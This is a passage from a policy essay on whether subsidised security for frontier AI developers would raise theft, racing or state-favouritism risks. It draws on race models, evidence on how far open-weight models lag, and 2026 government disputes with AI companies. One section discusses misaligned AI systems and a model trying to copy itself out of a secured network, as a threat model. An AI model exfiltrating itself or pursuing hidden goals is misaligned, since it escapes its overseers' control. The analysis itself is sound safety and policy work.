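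The company says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, as Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. It also says it has evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building. The complaint does not state what he meant to do with the recordings, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

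If they are true, they support the part of the objection that concerns people. An insider recorded executives at one of the world's richest developers, which also had its own models to help trace the device. A younger company with a handful of security staff might have taken longer to find it. A subsidy that paid only to protect the weights would leave each entrant open to such spying.

### What a thief gains over a free download

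A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only if it is better than what anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

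The estimate depends on how strictly catching up is defined. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also said the true gap may be wider because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading developers do not always release their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison. A thief inside a developer's network could take one of these unreleased models and get further ahead than the average lag suggests.

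Offensive cyber skill matters more here than average ability, and the lag in it looks slightly longer. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's February model on narrow tasks, but only Anthropic's model from the previous November on longer exercises. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but rated it significantly below the best closed American models.

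These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". A rival that can download a model half a year old gains about half a year by stealing the newest one, and less if the theft happens some months after training. The claim could still be right if progress speeds up sharply inside a few companies that keep their best models to themselves. But on the evidence from 2026, theft mostly gives others capabilities some months before they would have had them anyway.

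Those months may matter more for misuse than for competition. Software companies and governments can use the lag to fix weaknesses that the newest models reveal, before attackers have models just as good. A theft takes away that time, which is short but badly needed, and each additional developer makes a theft more likely.

The lag may also grow, which would make every holder a more valuable target. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and China's commerce ministry has proposed banning the export of certain AI attack tools and possibly limiting "world-leading" models, according to Ding and Anderson. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive skills of their recent models before release. If the best free models stop improving at the tasks thieves care about, stolen weights will keep their value for longer.

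American efforts to stop distillation could have a similar effect. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation. If the agencies are right that distillation is central to how these companies develop AI, blocking it would put them further behind American developers and leave stealing weights as one of the remaining ways to catch up.

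However, the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that stolen weights are worth less when inference, the running of a trained model, is expensive. Many recent models get their best results by working through a problem at length, and a thief would need enough chips to do the same. This would restrain a criminal group more than a state. It might restrain even China to some extent, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to an estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

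But a thief can do damage without running a model on the scale its developer does. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai that anyone can download, could carry out one serious kind of offensive cyber task for roughly $1,000 a time. High running costs are therefore a bigger obstacle to a thief who wants to build a rival AI industry than to one who wants to carry out a few attacks.

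The lag also affects which entrants the formula should count. A subsidised company whose best model is eight months behind the leaders has little that a thief couldn't download, so it adds almost nothing to *n*, however weak its defences. A company that catches up with the leaders because of the subsidy counts in full. The theft objection is therefore strongest against a subsidy that does what its supporters want and adds developers at the frontier, and weakest against one that produces a second tier.

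## The view that more developers would race faster and take more risks

A model can cause a catastrophe without anyone stealing it, if its developer misjudged what it would do. People who worry about this object to extra developers even when every one of them is well guarded. They argue that each attempt to build a very capable system carries some risk, so more attempts mean more risk even if every company works at its own pace. They also argue that rivals make one another hurry.

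### More draws from the urn

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems and others are aligned ones. In this comparison, every new project means more draws, and nobody can stop the drawing because nobody is in charge of all the projects.

The number of systems built matters this much only if one misaligned system outweighs several aligned ones. The commenter thinks it does, because attack is easier than defence. People are easy to kill, fear for their families makes extortion effective, and determined attackers often succeed (assassins have killed about 8 per cent of American presidents in office). An aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore give little protection. The commenter admits that killing everyone would be hard with present technology, but thinks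 a hostile system could gain power by doing much less. The commenter would prefer a single controlled process in which researchers inspect each system, use the good ones for alignment research, and build another only when they are confident it will be safe.

As with theft, the chance of at least one misaligned system rises with the number of projects. If each project had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing one, the overall chance would be 27 per cent with three projects and 57 per cent with eight. Real projects are not fully independent, because developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If the usual training methods are badly flawed, all three projects will probably produce misaligned systems, and five more will add little to the risk.

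Davidson answered that he hoped one responsible company could change everyone's behaviour. He expected better odds from five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than from a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. If each of the five instead had an independent 40 per cent chance, at least one would succeed 92 per cent of the time and at least one would fail 99 per cent of the time, compared with 40 and 60 per cent for a single project. Five projects therefore look much safer than one if a single success determines the outcome, but much more dangerous if a single failure does.

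The commenter doubted that companies would share their secrets, and also thought that perhaps fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one family of models was aligned and another was not. Davidson thought others would defer to those few, or to a government institute. He expects one good developer to matter more than one bad one for the next few years, but he conceded that this could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. This counts against an SL5 subsidy, because SL5 is still years away and the companies the subsidy let in would arrive closer to the time when Davidson thinks a single bad system could be decisive.

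State-grade security might make each developer somewhat safer. An isolated network with a limit on outgoing data should hinder a model that tries to copy itself out, much as it hinders a thief. But it does little to protect against a misaligned model that the developer trusts and uses.

### Racing for a patent

The argument that more competitors speed up a race predates AI. In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled firms competing for a patent, where each chooses how much to invest and only the first to succeed earns anything. When another firm joins, each of the others invests less because it is less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying. For example, if a lone firm would take ten years on average, and each of four firms would take twelve and a half because it invests less, the first of the four would succeed after about three years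 on average.

Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed a year later that each firm may even spend more when rivals join, if it pays for research as it goes instead of up front. Other economists found that competition can also reduce the incentive to innovate. Their evidence suggests an inverted U, in which more competition helps innovation up to a point and then hurts it, according to Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

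Economists often welcome patent races because early discovery usually benefits the public. But a race to build AI could harm everyone, including the winner. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts what two leading AI executives said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, but they describe the problem that models of AI races try to capture.

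### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added safety to a model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0.

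Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e* to the team. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d*, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays if:

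s − d > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > d/e

The leader can thus keep safety as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is and the more the teams dislike each other.

Extra teams raise the danger because they make a close second more likely. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At full enmity the leader's safety equals this gap, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. When enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the chances are 42 and 67 per cent.

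Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters much more than skipping precautions, and *e* stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster is only 12 per cent with two teams and 27 per cent with five.

More teams can even lower the danger if each knows only its own capability. A team with capability *c* then has an equilibrium safety of *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), capped at 1. With capabilities from 0 to 4 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. This is because the best of five teams is probably very capable, and a very capable team can be careful and still be likely to win. With capabilities from 0 to 1, the chance rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five, so more teams lower the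 danger only if capabilities are secret and skill mostly decides the race.

The EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model suits any technology in which the first team takes most of the benefit and can speed up by relaxing precautions. The assumption that the first team takes most of the benefit may be too strong for an industry where customers can switch to a later and better product. Teams in the model also choose their level of safety only once, so none can slow down after seeing a rival do so.

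### Gan's estimate of how much faster

The November preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule. In its model, three identical developers go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all.

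When the three race, each spends half its computing power on this research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that served their joint interest would cut the research share to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If the rule could add no more than a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

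The outcomes differ for two reasons. First, the developers are competing for a commercial prize that an earlier developer is more likely to win. If all three speed up together, nobody's odds improve, so the effort is wasted for the industry as a whole. Second, speeding up creates a hazard externality, because a developer that does so adds to the danger for all three but counts only its own third of the loss.

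Gan combines the two in a hurdle, which is how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a developer accepts it. For *N* developers the hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving earlier improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With three developers the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month, compared with 0.25 per cent under the common rule. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the three-developer hurdle, the hazard externality for 0.5 and ordinary discounting for the rest.

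The contest has such a large effect only when the externality is present, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger will risk more for the prize. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 per cent if the externality is removed first.

According to Proposition 2 in the preprint, increasing the number of developers, *N*, raises both parts of the hurdle, so each developer races at least as hard as before.

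| Developers | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, research reaches its maximum with four developers, because 5 per cent of computing power is reserved for safety. On these numbers, a subsidy that kept a third or fourth company in the race would speed it up a great deal, but one that raised the number from four to eight would not speed it up at all.

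Proposition 2 also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same however many developers there are. With a fourth developer, each accounts for a quarter of the total instead of a third, so the work of the first three becomes less dangerous. This assumption helps to isolate incentives, but it is hard to accept literally because a new company's data centre doesn't make anyone else's model safer.

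Gan also tries the more natural assumption that each developer brings a fixed danger of its own. Each developer's incentive to race is then strongest with three developers and weakens as more join. Gan's formula gives a hurdle of about 8.0 per cent with four developers and 7.5 per cent with five, so each would race slightly less hard. The total danger still rises with each added developer up to five, the largest number Gan tested. If four developers kept the pace of three, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 84 per cent, though their slightly slower research would reduce that a little. Beyond three developers, this version supports the urn argument better than the racing argument.

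### How much the assumptions decide

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model can therefore help identify what would make companies race that fast, but it isn't evidence that they do.

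The results depend heavily on the inputs. If an early arrival improved a developer's odds half as much, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, the common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance were below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although these are not specific to a takeoff at full speed.

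Gan's comparison of one developer slowing down with all of them doing so seems more useful than the exact number of months. If only one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the risk reduction the rule would bring. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves the race as fast as before.

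### Spreading a fixed pool of resources

A subsidised entrant would compete with existing developers for chips and researchers. Gan leaves out this competition by giving every new developer its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. In this model, more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

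They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

In this theory, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses once the number of firms passes the cutoff. When there are few firms, extra resources can let them pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A security subsidy that freed up money at three existing companies could therefore reduce the danger, while the same subsidy spread across many companies could increase it. The theory doesn't give the cutoff for the real industry.

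### What rivals can see of one another

The models differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe slows anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the danger appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides on timing, so even a very large danger deters nobody. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough danger can stop a race. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and the danger starts when the best AI model gets ahead of that research. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, a strategy of pacing replaces it as stable when the danger is high, and either can last in between.

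Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin*, the other paper by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches a similar result for firms that can stop only once. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the two develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not past a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop, both may continue until disaster.

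Both papers model two firms, although a footnote in *Racing to Ruin* extends the limit to any number of firms under perfect observation. When trust is imperfect, extra rivals probably make restraint harder. A company that was 95 per cent sure of each rival's restraint would be only 70 per cent sure that all seven rivals in a field of eight would hold back, assuming they act independently.

State-grade security could make this worse by hiding each developer's progress. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, however, secrecy can discourage a leader from cutting safety in response to a close rival. The results differ because teams in that model choose only once, so seeing a rival's restraint can't lead them to show restraint in return. The later papers seem the better guide for companies that develop models over several years.

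### What people do in an experimental race

Experiments have tested the theory only loosely. Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online to act as companies in a technology race. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or chose Unsafe development, moved one and a half steps and received higher immediate pay. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The risk of that loss grew with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

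Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely at the 90 per cent maximum than at 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They also measured players' attitudes to risk separately, and these did not predict the players' choices.

The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* overstates the paper's finding, which comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 80 per cent higher when the two were level and the player had last chosen Safe. The effect of position was less clear. When both had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This result barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance,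 and it missed that threshold when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

The experiment also had only two players in every race, so it can't show how adding more would change their behavior. Each player bore only the risk they took themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. People might take more risks when others share the consequences, or fewer to avoid harming others.

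*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players, but used language models instead of people. In races of three to five players, the frequency of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the race or miscalculated their payoffs. These results don't support a simple rule that more competitors mean more risk, but they are also weak evidence about how companies behave.

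### Whether a lagging entrant moves the leaders

A company that enters with government help may spend years behind the best developers. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model with public information, the leader responds only to the team in second place. If the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.6, and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3. An entrant at 0.5 would not change that, but one at 0.8 would cut it to 0.1.

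In Gan's model every rival has some chance of winning the prize, so even a distant one could have an effect. But with Gan's figures the effect is tiny. A fourth developer a year behind three tied leaders has about a 12 per cent chance of winning. Its presence reduces each leader's gain from arriving a little sooner by less than 1 per cent, provided the leader's share of the danger stays the same. If the companies had only the prize at stake, its presence would increase that gain by about 6 per cent.

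The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a company well behind the leaders to make them hurry much more, since they already compete with one another. It gives more reason to expect this from an entrant that catches up, particularly if only one or two companies led before. Companies might also compete to be safer, which could counter this pressure, though there is little evidence that they do.

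The developer that is behind may be the greater concern. If people who fall behind do take more risks, a young company with public money and impatient investors might cut precautions to catch up. Its models could also be dangerous while it is still behind. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the most advanced model, so a follower adds none until it catches up. But if models above some fixed level of capability are dangerous, a developer eight months behind adds its own risk when it reaches that level, eight months after the leader. The delay helps only if someone uses it to make the model safer.

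### Security and the race with a foreign rival

Protecting weights can also reduce the pressure to race, however many domestic developers there are. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the further ahead a country is, the less it needs to hurry. But the United States can't rely on its whole lead if China can steal the best American model. Better security protects more of that lead, giving the United States time it could use for safety work or a pause.

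Suppose the lead is 12 months and a theft from any leading developer would wipe it out. If three developers each face a 20 per cent chance of theft, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one model is stolen, so the lead averages about six months. A subsidy that cuts each developer's risk to 5 per cent raises that average to a little over ten months. If the subsidy also increases the number of developers to eight, the average falls to about eight months, still more than the original six. These figures are invented, but they show how better protection could outweigh the added risk of having several more targets.

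Davidson and Hadshar think stronger security would probably reduce racing, but they list ways it might not. Governments respond to the lead they believe they have, which may differ from the real one. Very weak security could also discourage racing, since developers have less reason to hurry if a rival will immediately copy what they build, though it would let dangerous models spread. A subsidy that leaves companies separate might provoke China less than a merger would, but China would still lose an easy way to catch up and might spend more on the alternatives. If falling behind makes people less careful, a wider American lead could make Chinese developers take more risks.

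A 12-month lead over China belongs to the American industry as a whole, so no single company can safely use it to slow down while its domestic rivals keep going. Security also protects each company's lead over the others. In Gan's model, developers that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. If the United States wants to keep findings from China and still use its lead to slow down, its developers will probably need a common rule, because security alone gives none of them a reason to slow down first.

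## The view that the state would choose national champions

People who worry about theft or racing assume that cheaper security would bring in new developers. People who fear national champions think it mostly wouldn't, because the government doesn't have enough of the most valuable help for every developer. Officials would have to choose who gets it, and would probably choose companies they already know. Those companies would then depend more on the state.

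### How scarce help turns into selection

A legislature can increase security funding fairly quickly, but it can't produce experienced people as fast. CISA was already short of testers in 2025, the agency that handles clearances had a backlog, and Nevo's plan for government data centres starts with a few small prototypes. If the government had 60 cleared specialists who could attack a facility the way a foreign intelligence service would, and each developer needed 20, it could serve three developers. If eight applied, it would have to turn five away, however large its budget.

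The chosen companies get more than help with security. With state-grade security, they can bid for sensitive government work that their rivals can't take on. Investors may treat the government's choice as a sign that contracts will follow. Once an intelligence agency relies on a company's models, officials have a reason to rescue that company if it runs out of money. The rejected companies have to pay for their own security. A security requirement might force them to stop developing frontier models, since RAND thought a developer would probably need the government's help to reach SL5.

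Rationing the subsidy can cancel its effect on entry even when companies can buy security for themselves. In the earlier example of projects that share a revenue of 110, there is room for four, or five if the government pays for everyone's security. If it pays for only three companies, a fifth still can't enter, because its share of the revenue would be 22 and its training and security would cost 25. The number stays at four, and each subsidized company is 5 better off. The fourth company's profit is only 2.5, so it loses money if the other three use their extra money to take a tenth of its revenue.

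The state could choose national champions without corruption. An official with eight applicants for three places in a subsidized security programme has a good reason to protect the most capable models first, because a thief would gain most from them, and this favours the companies already in front.

### Who can sponsor a company

American security programmes have long selected companies through sponsorship. A company that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance, an official decision that the company as a whole may have access to classified information. Under the federal rules for classified contractors, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs the access for a particular piece of government work. The company can't apply on its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines its ownership, its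 senior managers and any foreign influence over it.

A developer that sells only to the public cannot get a facility clearance until it finds a government customer or a cleared partner. That partner could be a cloud provider or defence contractor that has invested in one of the developer's rivals. If a security subsidy used the same system, a new developer might have to ask a rival's investor to help it qualify.

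FedRAMP, the federal scheme that authorises cloud services for government use, worked similarly for most of its history. A provider needed either an agency willing to sponsor its application or selection by the Joint Authorization Board, a panel of chief information officers from three departments and agencies. The board selected only about a dozen services a year, so a provider without a sponsor could meet every technical requirement and still have no way to prove it.

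Two reforms changed this. In 2024 the White House budget office replaced the board with one that oversees the scheme instead of reviewing applications. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Its first pilot let providers of low-risk services apply without a sponsor and submit evidence that software could check. A second pilot extended the approach to moderate-risk services. Officials still set priorities, and in August 2025 they moved conversational AI services for federal workers up the queue. Each agency also still decides whether to use an authorised service.

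The reform shows that sponsorship is a policy choice, at least where software can check most of the evidence. State-grade security is harder to open to companies without a sponsor. Software can confirm that a company encrypts its data, but people have to inspect the shielded room, vet the staff and carry out the simulated attack. Rationing was needed because few people can do this work.

### South Korea's open contest

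South Korea has tried to select AI developers openly. In 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT invited companies to compete for help in building foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The country wanted domestic models that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading ones. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to review them about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

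The main prize was computing power. The ministry offered each team about 500 advanced Nvidia chips at the start, and 1,000 or more to those that passed later reviews. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were renting chips to the programme, used their own in the first round. The teams could also get training data and help recruiting researchers from abroad.

The first review came in January 2026. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and users' assessments for 25. LG AI Research came first in all three. NC AI had the lowest total of the five and dropped out. Naver Cloud scored well enough to stay, but the ministry disqualified it because the image-processing component of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry held that a team had to start from blank weights and train them itself to count as independent.

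This left three teams, one fewer than planned, so the ministry reopened a place. Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to apply again. In February the ministry chose Motif Technologies, a startup, over another startup, Trillion Labs. The offer included 768 Nvidia B200 chips and the right to use the official label "K-AI company".

The programme partly supports the view that the state would choose national champions, since the state rationed its help and intended to finish with two companies. But its choices don't look like simple favouritism. The ministry eliminated one of the country's most powerful internet companies and admitted a startup, and it explained both decisions using criteria that outsiders could discuss.

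The criterion that eliminated Naver Cloud was also the most disputed. In the weeks before the review, critics accused several teams of borrowing from Chinese models, and engineers argued about how much a team could reuse and still claim to have built a model from scratch. Naver described the borrowed component as a technical choice that did not affect the core of its model. The ministry decided how much reuse to allow only while it was judging the entries. Because the teams disagreed about what the published criterion meant, it did little to limit the ministry's discretion.

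Losing the contest did not force either company out of AI. Naver has its own data centres and kept developing its models, while NC AI turned to models for particular industries. A startup that depended on the state's chips might have fared worse, so rejection would probably harm a small developer more than it harmed these two companies.

The comparison with security has another limit. The teams released their models for anyone to download, so outsiders could check much of the ministry's technical reasoning. In a contest for SL5 help, officials would compare the companies' security weaknesses, which they couldn't publish without helping thieves.

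### American discretion in 2026

In 2026 the United States ran no such contest and had no security subsidy, but it had several disputes over how officials treated individual AI companies. By June, Axios' *AI+ Government* was describing a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

**Stakes in AI companies.** In early June, officials were considering a plan for the government to own shares in leading developers. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a fund whose returns might go to American households. White House officials had discussed the idea with Altman for more than a year. Trump confirmed the talks and presented the plan as a way to make the public a partner in the companies' success. The size of the stakes and the list of companies were still undecided.

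A government that owned part of a developer would profit when that developer beat its rivals, so it would have little reason to help a newcomer with security. If it held equal stakes in every large developer, it would have no reason to prefer one of them, but it would still have reason to prefer all of them to a newcomer. The June talks don't show that any of this happened, but there was a firmer precedent in quantum computing. Deutscher also reported that the Commerce Department had agreed in May to give nine companies in that industry $2.013 billion in grants in exchange for shares.

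A president can also influence a company without taking a stake in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. The episode concerns a chip maker, but it is better evidence of personal favour than the talk of stakes, because the president intervened for a particular person and succeeded.

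The government's influence over releases of new models grew quickly over the summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. An anonymous senior White House official called the order a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

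The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Officials negotiated these terms in private, so other developers couldn't use them to learn what they would have to do.

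OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default but accepted it as the best way to reach wider release. The wider release came about two weeks later.

In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a copy of the CNBC report). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle and notes that the White House calls participation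 voluntary.

These events show that officials can delay a product and influence who buys it, sometimes without a published rule. They are weaker evidence that the government was choosing a champion, because for a few weeks it restricted both leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, while any competitor with a slightly weaker model was free to sell it. A security programme might work the same way, with officials using the help they give mainly to control the most capable developers.

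The military's dispute with Anthropic is the closest example of the state excluding one AI company while working with others. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. The department later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on 27 February 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. By May, eight other technology companies had agreements to supply AI for classified systems, and Anthropic did not.

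In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations. She found that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and acted out of a "desire to make a public example" of the company. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government pointed to a case in which Claude would not answer an agency's researchers, and to Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious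 intent.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed out that the defence secretary had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

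Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the department's reasons on television two days later. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms of service rule out weapons development and battlefield management. He argued that most companies in the military's supply chain do that kind of work, so a supplier that forbids it is a risk. A military that couldn't rely on a tool during an operation would have good reason not to buy it. It is less clear whether it also needed to stop its contractors from using the tool.

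The appeals court's deference matters more for a security subsidy than the dispute over weapons does. If a similarly broad law let officials decide who got SL5 help, they could refuse a developer because they disliked its terms of use, and a court might ask only whether the refusal was reasonable. A developer that wanted the help would have a reason to drop its restrictions beforehand.

But Anthropic did very well commercially without the Pentagon. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and it listed on the stock exchange in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Some of the publicity helped, since Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order. Anthropic had many other customers, so losing one did not ruin it. It would be much more serious for a company to lose access to protection that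 the law required, and the dispute provides no evidence about that case.

The dispute also shows that government departments do not always make the same choice. While the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's products, the Commerce Department kept an agreement to test the company's models before release. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* describes the department's similar agreements with those three companies. A developer that one department rejects might still get help from another, unless a single office controls all the help.

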